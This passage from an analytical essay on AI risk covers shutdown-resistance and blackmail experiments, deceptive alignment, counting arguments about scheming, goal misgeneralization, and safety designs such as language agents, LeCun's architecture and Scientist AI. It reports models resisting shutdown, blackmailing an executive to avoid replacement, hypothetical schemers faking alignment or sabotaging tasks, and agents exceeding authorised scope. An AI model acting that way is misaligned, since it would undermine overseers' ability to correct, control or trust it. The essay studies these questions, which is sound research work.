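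The two explanations overlap. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will resist shutdown when shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal. A model whose goal is to finish the problems therefore has a reason to resist, but if its goal is to follow the highest-priority instruction, the rewritten prompt removes that reason. The result is evidence that o3 did not value its continued operation for its own sake, since a clearer instruction would not have removed that reason to resist.

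Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to company email found emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway. This bears on Thorstad's argument because a model that can explain why an act is wrong may still commit it.

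The percentages do not estimate how often a deployed model would behave this way. Anthropic built the scenario so that harmful action was nearly the only way for the model to avoid replacement or protect its assigned goal, and it knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have treated the situation as a story, in which an affair mentioned early is likely to matter later. When Anthropic sorted runs by whether Claude Opus 4 wrote that the situation was real or a test, the model had blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs it judged real and 6.5 per cent of those it judged a test. This is evidence that the model was not just playing along with an obvious test, although what a model says it believes does not reliably show why it acted.

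Both experiments measured behavior under pressure, whereas the theorems concern what agents tend to do across a wide range of goals. A closer test of instrumental convergence would keep the instructions the same, vary the task, and compare runs in which shutdown would prevent the model from completing the task with runs in which it would not. Resistance across many unrelated tasks, but only when shutdown would prevent completion, would support the instrumental explanation. If a model resisted equally in both cases, it would more likely be imitating stories about AI or following a habit from training. As of September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still called it an open empirical question whether leading models internally represent shutdown as a cost.

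## The argument that training will produce unintended goals

The theorems about power concern agents that already have goals. Developers do not write a goal into a neural network when they train it, and many different internal goals could produce the outputs that training rewards. Developers therefore cannot tell from good performance which goal the network has learned, or whether it has one at all. Some researchers conclude that trained systems may pursue goals nobody intended, and may hide those goals until they can gain power.

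### Optimizers inside a trained network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A system's behaviour alone therefore does not settle whether it is an optimizer, since that depends on its internal workings.

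Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. Hubinger and his co-authors call it the base optimizer, and the measure it uses the base objective. If training produces a network that runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective that guides its search is the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training.

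The paper's main illustration is evolution, which selected organisms for spreading their genes and, in humans, produced brains that can plan. Yet people mostly plan for things like food and companionship, and some decide not to have children. The paper presents this only as an analogy, one that probably would not hold up under close scrutiny.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and some other red objects, an agent with the second goal would competently head for the red objects. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere else.

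Sometimes the training data contain enough information to tell two goals apart, but training cannot use it. Suppose a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else does, and reward arrives when the lamp lights. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button press. But an agent that values light and an agent that values button presses will both press the button as often as they can, and because training acts only on behavior, it cannot favor one goal over the other.

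### What makes a learned search more likely

Training on simple tasks need not produce search, since a few fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to become more useful as tasks became more varied, and they used a simple model to explain why.

Optimization in this model comes in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining candidates. Let P be the total that training supplies and N the number of different situations, each of which needs its own way of behaving. The network performs x bits of search when it runs, and training must spend f(x) bits to build that ability. Training has to spread whatever is left over all N situations, while the network can direct its whole search at the situation it is in. The total for each situation is

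(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search takes 50 bits to build. With 10 situations, using all of P on fixed rules provides 100 bits for each situation. Each bit of search would add 1 bit per situation but take away 5 bits of fixed rules. With 100 situations, fixed rules provide only 10 bits for each, while using all of P on search provides 20. Search becomes the better use of the bits once there are more than 50 situations. Hubinger and his co-authors admit that the model makes questionable assumptions and that N, the number of situations, is vague because it depends on how finely someone divides up an environment.

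They discussed several other features of the task and the architecture:

| Feature | Expected effect on mesa-optimizers | Can a developer check it before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks | More likely | Yes, roughly, from the training plan |
| Tasks that require predicting people, who plan | More likely | Yes |
| Memory carried from step to step, as in a recurrent network | More likely | Yes, from the architecture |
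| Greater model capacity | More likely | Yes |
| A bias towards algorithms with short descriptions | More likely | Only where the developer adds the bias deliberately |
| A penalty on computing time | Less likely | Yes |
| A search procedure that programmers build in | Less likely | Yes |
| A path of small improvements that leads to a search procedure | Necessary | No |

The last row matters because training changes weights in small steps, and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance at all. The other rows give the direction of an effect but not its size, and some features have opposing effects. A time penalty discourages search, but if a mesa-optimizer arises anyway, the penalty favours one that pursues a convenient proxy for the base objective, since working out what the base objective requires takes time.

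Large language models have most of the features that favour a learned search. They train on very varied text, and predicting that text means predicting people. However, the fixed number of steps in a forward pass makes a learned search less likely. Latent reasoning would remove that limit, so on this account it would make a learned search easier for training to produce, as well as harder to detect.

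The forecast is hard to check. Hubinger and colleagues warned that it would be difficult to tell whether a given network is a mesa-optimizer, because researchers had only limited ways to interpret networks and no precise general definition of an optimizer.

### From an unintended goal to scheming

A capable mesa-optimizer might work out what training rewards and perform well in order to keep its own goal, which Hubinger and his co-authors call deceptive alignment. In their example, an agent runs the same task five times. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change the agent's goal only after the first and second runs. If the agent goes to B immediately, training changes its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the other three.

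This requires an agent that has a goal extending beyond the next change to its weights, knows roughly what training selects for, and expects the threat of modification to end. The paper cautions that showing these conditions are possible does not show they are likely.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, took up the question of likelihood. By scheming he means performing well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for the model itself or for other AIs. He imagines a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. His counting argument runs as follows:

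1. A model that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. It might value gold coins in the episode, something that nearly always accompanies them, or reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, such as maximising paperclips or staples over all time, because performing well now is a means to power later.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers that score well than possible non-schemers that do.
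4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Step 2 assumes that scheming works. Carlsmith is unsure of this, because training might keep changing a model's goals even while the model performs well.

He also hesitates over step 4, which would follow if training picked at random among all the models that score well. He notes that most arrangements of car parts are not a car, yet people build cars. To show how little a large count might matter, he supposes there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer. If one step of training can halve the number of candidates, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a very large training run might have more than a million steps.

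He finds a looser version, the "hazy counting argument", more persuasive. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal. Overall, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model of somewhat more than human ability that understands its situation and was trained with standard methods on varied, long tasks.

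### How much a simple goal would save

A related argument uses simplicity in place of numbers:

1. Training tends to favour simple algorithms, perhaps because an algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free for earning reward.
2. A non-schemer's goal must closely fit what training rewards, which may be complicated.
3. A schemer can have the simplest of an enormous range of long-term goals.
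4. So a schemer can be simpler, and training will favour it, other things being equal.

Carlsmith accepts that schemers' goals can probably be simpler but estimates that the advantage is tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then uses at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A schemer would not save that much, because it has to understand honesty to imitate it. It would save only on whatever connects a concept to the model's motives. If the model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label could pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving would be at most about 50 parameters, or one part in twenty billion.

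However, a schemer has to do extra thinking. It has to work out that it should perform well, keep checking whether the time has come to act, and avoid the traps that developers set for it. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs the benefits of a simpler goal. Developers might be able to increase the disadvantage by putting models under time pressure or making them reason in text that people can read.

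Carlsmith also notes that the simplicity argument has an odd implication. If training selected very strongly for simple goals, a schemer might want as much hydrogen as possible, even if its training had been entirely about gold coins. He finds goals connected with the training more plausible.

### Whether the same count would rule out learning

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. A network that overfits gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, so counting alone implies that training will almost always produce an overfitted network.

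They work this out for a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training data contained 992 pairs. A function that gets those 992 right can give any of the 19,999 answers to each remaining pair, so the number of functions with a perfect training score is

19,999^99,999,008

Nearly all of them are useless on new sums. The network nevertheless generalised to sums it had not seen.

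Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that such bad networks exist by producing some, using an added reward for failing on held-out examples. These networks were almost perfect on their training data but scored below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing would give 50. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5 per cent, even though many of the bad ones were close by in the space of possible weights.

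Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give all outcomes equal probability. The results depend on how one divides the outcomes. The rule works well for the six faces of a die, but if one applies it to every orientation in which a die could come to rest, it predicts that dice will often balance on a corner.

They also doubt that a network stores its goal in a separate place, where training might put almost any goal. They see goals as a way of describing patterns in behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that generates many treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, they expect it to find ones that fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning an operating room and never operating, rather than cunning plans to prevent lawsuits.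 This challenges an assumption in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which concedes in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

Having rejected indifference, Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

Evan Hubinger and others replied that the essay had counted the wrong things. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function, and simple functions have more settings than complicated ones. If 20 bits describe a network, a rule that needs only 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 32,768 descriptions produce it. Only four descriptions produce a rule that needs 18 bits, so a count of descriptions favours the simple rule by about 8,000 to 1. By this count, networks should learn to add, and unintended goals could still be likely if many of them are simple.

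One participant in the discussion of the essay asked what counting possible goals adds once simplicity determines how likely each one is. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but it is still easy to make a guess that is close. The reply was that one multiplies the number of possibilities by their probabilities. That is correct, but it weakens the argument considerably, because the probabilities depend on what training favours. Without evidence about training, a long list of possible goals is little reason to expect unintended ones.

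Belrose has offered some evidence of this kind. Theory suggests that networks start out biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A schemer, however, must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. But the theory describes networks before training, and trained language models sometimes respond sharply to small changes in input. For example, a clearer instruction about priorities removed o3's resistance to shutdown.

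The comparison with overfitting also has a weakness. The success of deep learning is strong evidence against overfitting because overfitted networks fail on new examples. A schemer would do well on ordinary new examples, since looking competent and cooperative serves its purpose, so the same success is only weak evidence against scheming. Belrose and Pope are right that numbers alone do not make scheming likely, but they have not shown that its probability is as low as one in a thousand. That estimate depends mostly on claims about training's biases, which they only sketch.

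The dispute was still open in May 2026, when *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* compared it with Bertrand's paradox. If an equilateral triangle is inscribed in a circle, the probability that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means. It is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are picked at random, 1/2 if its midpoint is picked at random along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is picked at random from the whole area of the circle. According to the post, counting still provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from the way developers train AI.

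A critic replied that friendly goals would occupy a tiny part of almost any space one might choose. The author answered that only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes for animals at least as clever as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. The critic's own illustrative numbers support the author. The critic used the count only for the starting point, a vanishingly small chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly. Assumptions about training then raised that chance to about 20 per cent after pre-training and perhaps 50 per cent after further training.

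### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* soon reported a real counterpart to the red-door example. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earned reward for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

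Surprisingly, placing the coin at random in only a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem. A participant in the debate over Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that simply counting possible goals gives no reason to expect this, because an astronomical number of strange goals would fit the new training levels too. Another replied that the CoinRun agent was far too simple to scheme. A model that understood its training could collect the coin wherever it appeared and keep an unrelated goal, so moving the coin would not correct that goal.

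The CoinRun experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. It does not show how often this happens, because the training levels gave the agent no way to tell that goal from the intended one. The agent's behaviour also does not show that it was a mesa-optimizer, since a fixed habit of running right would look the same.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

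An agent that pursues the wrong goal should fail in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent the failures of language models are. They generally gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and close to 1 for a model whose errors are nearly all inconsistent.

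The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered questions about AI risk and multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and they fixed bugs in real software. On all these tasks, the models' failures became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, which might explain the pattern. So Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning were substantially less consistent, although about as many were correct.

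Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as consistent or less so, although this trend was noisy.

Another experiment came closer to the idea of a mesa-optimizer. The team trained Transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep moving there reliably over many steps.

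Hägele and his co-authors conclude that failures of advanced AI will often resemble industrial accidents and are less likely to involve steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Their results are good evidence about the models and tasks they studied, but extending them to scheming is risky. They believe the training objectives for their tasks roughly matched what people wanted, and they worry that if an objective is badly specified, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve.

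Their measure could also fail to detect a goal on which a model acts only occasionally. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and picks the right one nine times in ten. If we write each answer as a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the other, the average squared error is 0.2, of which 0.02 is bias and 0.18 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 90 per cent. A model that deliberately sabotaged one task in ten, always in the same way and for the same reason, would get the same score. We would expect this sort of record from a scheming model, which would behave well most of the time and act harmfully when it saw an opportunity.

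### Estimating how often training goes wrong

One clear case shows that something can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. Goldstein's bad networks, for example, exist in large numbers, yet ordinary training did not produce them. Estimating frequency requires a sample and a clear idea of what the sample represents. *The Hot Mess of AI* sampled models' answers, so it can support claims about how often those models make inconsistent errors on tasks like the ones it used.

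A percentage can also describe the wrong population. Anthropic's 96 per cent blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4, for example, is a share of runs of a single model. Carlsmith's 25 per cent and Belrose and Pope's 0.1 per cent concern how training turns out, so for comparison with them, all the runs of one model count as a single case.

Carlsmith's figure of 25 per cent and Belrose and Pope's of 0.1 per cent can be treated as rates at which training produces schemers. If researchers had a perfect test for scheming and found no schemers among 11 suitable, independently trained models, a rate of 25 per cent would look doubtful, because it would produce that result only about 4 per cent of the time. Casting the same doubt on any rate above 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 models without a schemer. Real evidence would be weaker, because a schemer would try to pass the test and because companies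 reuse data and methods from one model to the next. Finding a schemer would be informative much sooner, since the chance of at least one among the 11 would be about 1 per cent at Belrose and Pope's rate and 96 per cent at Carlsmith's.

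## Designs that their authors expect to be safe

Good performance may not show a developer which goal a network has learned, so the developer might try to avoid the problem through the system's design. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini favour agents whose goals are written in a text file that anyone can read. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, would build the goals into a component that training cannot change. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would build a system that has no goals. All of them argue that their designs would make the finished system safer, and each argument has some merit. It is hard to tell, though, how much of the safety comes from the design and how much depends on training going well or on people using the product with restraint.

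### Goals in plain text

A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores the results as text. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) describes the agent's parts in terms of everyday psychology. Some of the stored sentences serve as its beliefs, and others as its desires, plans and observations. They have these roles because the surrounding program determines which sentences go to the model at each point and what happens to the reply.

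Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town of language agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent starts with a written backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. Its observations go into a long file called the memory stream. The file soon becomes unwieldy, so the language model (GPT-3.5) scores memories for importance and picks the ones relevant to the moment. It also draws general conclusions from them and adds these to the file. Each day the model writes a plan and revises it when something unexpected happens. One agent, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day canvassing. By the end of the day, the whole town was discussing his chances.

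Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this structure eases three problems with training by reward:

- A reward often fails to express what the designer wants. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent gets the instruction in English, and a model such as GPT-4 already knows that flipping a brick is not stacking it.
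- An agent may learn to value a means as an end. In one experiment, agents trained where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce went on collecting keys when there were far more keys than chests. A language agent that knows what keys are for would stop once it had enough.
- People cannot read a goal off a network's weights, but they can open a language agent's file. The network underneath remains opaque. So do the neurons of a human being, and we still explain what people do by their beliefs and desires.

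Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then tried to quantify the benefit. Carlsmith had earlier estimated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned artificial general intelligence by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. They lowered three of these, two "very substantially" and one "moderately", and showed the resulting risk under a generous and a cautious reading of those words.

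| Step | Carlsmith | Generous reading | Cautious reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that perform similarly | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
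| Product | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The two results differ by a factor of nearly 40 only because they assign different numbers to the same two adverbs. The philosophers offer the figures as illustrations and say they find it hard to assign precise probabilities. The figures also depend on both how safe language agents would be if developers used them and how likely developers are to use them.

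Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's forecast has held up well. They expected language agents to spread because these agents plan better than rival designs and take instructions in ordinary language. The agents that leading companies now sell are language models that call tools and keep notes in text. The conditional claim has held up less well.

### How reinforcement learning changed the argument

The safety argument depended on the file supplying the goal and the language model supplying common sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered the possibility that a future model, which they called GPT-10, might develop its own goals and plan a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly served them. They thought this less worrying than it sounds, because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. Its weights also stay the same while the agent runs, so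 it could pursue a long-term scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. An older model such as GPT-4 could also grade each plan for danger, or the agent could act only when ten copies of the model all recommended the same plan.

In 2023 it was fair to describe many language models as not goal-directed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) likewise holds that a model which has learned only to match human text is not goal-directed, although developers usually make it goal-directed with later training. Reasoning models get a great deal of this later training, mostly through rewards for solving problems and completing tasks with tools. Language agents were supposed to work without a reward function, but the language model inside them has now been trained with one.

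This weakens several of the earlier reassurances. A model that has spent much of its training taking actions has had many chances to learn that its outputs control an agent. An instruction in English no longer fully determines the agent's goal, because the model may have learned to satisfy automatic checks even when that isn't what the instruction's writer wanted. The text in the file may no longer be as legible or honest as the argument requires.

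Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conceded that language agents might struggle with tasks that need know-how or experimentation, which would give developers a reason to invest in reinforcement learning. They suggested confining it to separate modules for narrow tasks. Developers instead applied it to the language model itself, so they no longer face the choice the paper describes between language agents and reinforcement learning agents.

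Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were also too quick to dismiss the problem of misleading explanations. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes gave an answer because the prompt hinted at it, then justified the answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that a language agent would not receive biased prompts. But an agent that reads web pages and messages takes in text from people with all sorts of motives, so its owner cannot guarantee that its prompts are unbiased. They also replied that GPT-4 did not make the mistake when they tried it, but a good result from one model is weak evidence about its successors, as OpenAI's monitoring tests on Astra have since shown.

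In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents exceeded their authorised scope even though their task was written in plain language. But their readable reasoning helped investigators to reconstruct events, which would have been much harder without such a record. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had thought that written plans would make it much easier to detect and disable a power-seeking agent, perhaps automatically, but in this incident the text was most useful afterwards.

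The architecture does provide a modest but useful guarantee. If an agent's only long-term memory is a text file, anything it carries from one day to the next has to pass through that file, where people can look at it. Training determines whether the model acts on what is written in the file and whether the words mean what they seem to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe how even a well-behaved agent might go wrong. A mining submersible, out of contact with its owners, meets an unknown form of intelligent life that the mining harms. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the submersible might keep mining, though they think a human might too, and they expect its reasons to remain readable.

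The design does not stop a user from giving the agent a harmful goal. In a reply to a critic named Yum, Kirk-Giannini stresses that the paper's claim covers only catastrophes in which people lose control, not deliberate misuse. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted a version on a forum, a reader raised a related worry about attacks on the underlying model. The agent follows instructions in English, which is convenient for its owner, but an attacker can write such instructions too. Paul Christiano had studied the danger of attacks in a somewhat similar design and had proposed burdensome defences.

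### Objective-driven AI

LeCun's design has a separate place for what the system is trying to do. LeCun (2022) gave each module a single function:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts future states.
- The cost module computes a single number for the agent's "discomfort".
- The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost.
- Short-term memory stores past states and what they cost.
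- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task in hand.

The cost module has two parts, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, and training cannot alter it. It measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a built-in rule. The critic is a trainable network that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost, so that the agent can take account of trouble that lies beyond its plan. In simplified form, the actor chooses actions so as to minimise

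I(s₁) + I(s₂) + … + I(s_T) + V(s_T)

where s₁ to s_T are the states that the world model predicts, I is the intrinsic cost together with any cost for the current task, and V is the critic's estimate of what will follow.

LeCun (2024) lists controllability among the design's aims, and LeCun (2026) says its actions come from a search "subject to safety guardrails". This mechanism is appealing because it gives developers a place to add rules, which a language model that has learned to be careful lacks. For example, a developer who wants a robot to keep away from people can add a penalty for touching them, and the actor will then apply it to every plan it considers, including plans for situations that never came up in training.

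Still, the cost applies to predicted states, and the predictions come from a trained network. Suppose a kitchen robot can take a short route that costs 3 or a long one that costs 5, and that touching a person costs 100. If the world model gives the short route a 0.1 per cent chance of contact, its expected cost is 3 + 0.1 = 3.1, so the robot takes it. If the real chance is 10 per cent, the real expected cost is 13, and the robot has chosen the dangerous route even though the guardrail worked as its programmer intended.

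A better planner can make errors in a learned world model more harmful. Bengio and colleagues observe that when a system searches for plans inside a learned model that is sometimes overconfident, it can find "false treasures", plans that succeed in the model but not in reality. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is that the top plan scores well because of a model error. A stronger planner therefore needs a more accurate world model, or at least one that estimates its own uncertainty well.

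### Byrnes's objection to the fixed cost

Even with a perfect world model, designers would still have to decide what to put in the cost. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, discusses this problem in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He notes that LeCun presents the design as a path to AI that is "controllable and steerable", and even kind and empathetic. Byrnes thinks the design might lead to such AI, but only if somebody solves a hard technical problem that is still open. The problem centres on the intrinsic cost, which he loosely compares to innate drives in people.

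An engineer can write a cost for a low battery or a collision because sensors measure these, but no sensor measures whether a person has been deceived. To penalise deception, the cost module would have to detect it in a predicted state of the world, which takes concepts that the system acquires only by learning. The engineer could train a second network to recognise harm and then freeze it, but the hard-wired component would then contain a learned one, which could fail in new situations just as the agent that ran past the coin did. Freezing the network also creates a problem because the world model keeps learning. The internal variables that describe a state may gradually change their meaning, while the frozen network continues to respond to them as before.

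Byrnes expects designs of roughly this kind, in which a planner uses a learned world model to serve built-in drives, to be seriously misaligned by default. He and LeCun largely agree about what advanced AI will look like, but they disagree about how hard it is to choose the drives. Byrnes has the better argument here, because if the objective is mistaken, an immutable cost function keeps it in place just as firmly.

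He also argues, with good reason, that evidence from language models transfers poorly to such systems. Language models first learn by imitating what people write, and they pick up many ordinary scruples from it. A system built to LeCun's design would search for actions that minimise a cost function, so a scruple would affect its actions only if the cost function included it. The polite behaviour of today's chatbots is therefore weak evidence that such a system would be safe. If models blackmailed fictional executives partly because they were imitating stories, we can't learn much about the design's risks from that result either.

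The safety claims for objective-driven AI thus rest on quite different supports:

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Training will not rewrite the intrinsic cost | Architecture |
| The agent compares the predicted costs of plans before it acts | Architecture |
| The predicted costs are close to the real ones | Training of the world model |
| The critic foresees trouble beyond the end of the plan | Training of the critic |
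| The intrinsic cost reflects what people care about | The designer's skill in specifying it |
| Nobody removes a guardrail or sets a harmful task | Restraint by developers and users |

### What LeCun's company has published

An earlier analysis, *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, described the design as worth studying partly because LeCun ran a Meta laboratory with enormous resources. He has since left to co-found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) in Paris. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported in March that investors had put in $1.03 billion when the company was less than three months old. That is a serious investment in the architecture, but a small one compared with what the largest companies spend on language models.

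AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) explains that much of what cameras and other sensors record is unpredictable, so the company builds world models that learn an abstract representation of the world and ignore the unpredictable details. LeCun calls the method a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts the next representation, whereas a generative model would predict every pixel.

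Leaving unpredictable details out of the representation is sensible engineering, but it can affect safety because the cost function can respond only to what the representation keeps. Ignoring the movement of leaves is harmless, but a child running into the road may be just as unpredictable and matters a great deal. The plans also consist of learned vectors, so a monitor would have nothing like a chain of thought to read. On the serial-depth argument, a long plan would count as one long opaque calculation unless someone trained the system to explain it.

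The company's research so far mainly addresses whether the design can be made to work. The newsletter French Tech Journal describes earlier JEPA systems as notoriously fragile to build, and reports that *LeWorldModel*, a 2026 paper from LeCun's team, might change that. A later paper stacks several JEPAs in a hierarchy. Each level takes the agent's actions into account and predicts further ahead than the one below. All five authors sign as AMI researchers, which had been rare, according to French Tech Journal (2026). According to LeCun's slides from April, AMI's agentic systems already plan with a world model. Such progress makes adoption more likely and improves the predictions on which guardrails rely, but it does not answer Byrnes's question about the contents of the cost.

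### A scientist with no goals

Bengio and his colleagues want to avoid having to choose an AI's drives, so they propose a design, Scientist AI, that is meant to have no goals. They distinguish three "pillars of agency": intelligence, affordances (the ability to act on the world) and goal-directedness, which they define as a preference for one outcome over another. They think a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way that people fear from advanced agents. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but limits the affordances to stating probabilities.

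The system has two components. A world model proposes theories that explain the available data, in the form of statements about causes and effects that people can read. An inference machine, which is a neural network, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. The theories get their weights from Bayes' rule, with a bonus for simplicity:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−L)

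Here L is the number of bits it takes to state the theory. Ten extra bits reduce a theory's prior weight by a factor of 1,024.

The inference machine then averages over the theories, and this is meant to make the system cautious. Suppose two theories fit the data about a new chemical process. One has a weight of 70 per cent and gives a 1 per cent chance of a deadly leak, while the other has a weight of 30 per cent and gives a 90 per cent chance. The average is

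0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.277

or about 28 per cent. Ordinary training gives a network no reason to keep both theories in play, so it might settle on the more probable one and report a risk of 1 per cent.

Scientist AI also treats text differently than a language model does. If a website claims that a vaccine is harmful, the system records that someone wrote this and leaves open whether it is true. It can then look for the best explanation, which may be that the vaccine is harmful or that the writer was mistaken or lying. Bengio and colleagues hope this will let the system learn from human writing without adopting human motives.

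The predictor is meant to help scientists, help design more advanced AI safely, and act as a guardrail on other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example of a guardrail in which an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and a separate layer allows the patch only if the estimates are within preset limits. Even scientific experiments need not involve an agent, because the system can rank possible experiments by how much they would reduce uncertainty about which theory is right, and people can carry out the ones they choose.

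### From the ideal optimum to a trained network

The most distinctive claim for Scientist AI is that more computation should bring its answers closer to the correct ones. Given the data and the preference for simple theories, each well-posed question has one correct probability, and the network achieves the best possible score on its training objective only by outputting that probability. The world model can generate as many practice questions as the computers can process, so a shortage of real data does not limit the training of the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with agents trained by reward, which may need a lot of computation to discover how to cheat and so can become more dangerous as they get more of it.

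This claim is about the limit of training and doesn't specify how large the error will be after any finite amount, which is all a developer can do. Bengio and colleagues say that the trained network will not be at the optimum, so the kind of mistakes it makes matters most.

In Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, three sorts are distinguished.

The network may give weight to a false theory, get a probability slightly wrong, or miss a good theory. A false theory that predicts harm mostly makes the system too cautious. Developers can measure small errors in probability and widen the safety margin to match. Bengio considers missing a good theory the most serious of these errors.

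The chemical process shows why. Suppose training has left the second theory with a weight of 0.1 per cent when it should have 30. The network then reports

0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.9 ≈ 0.011

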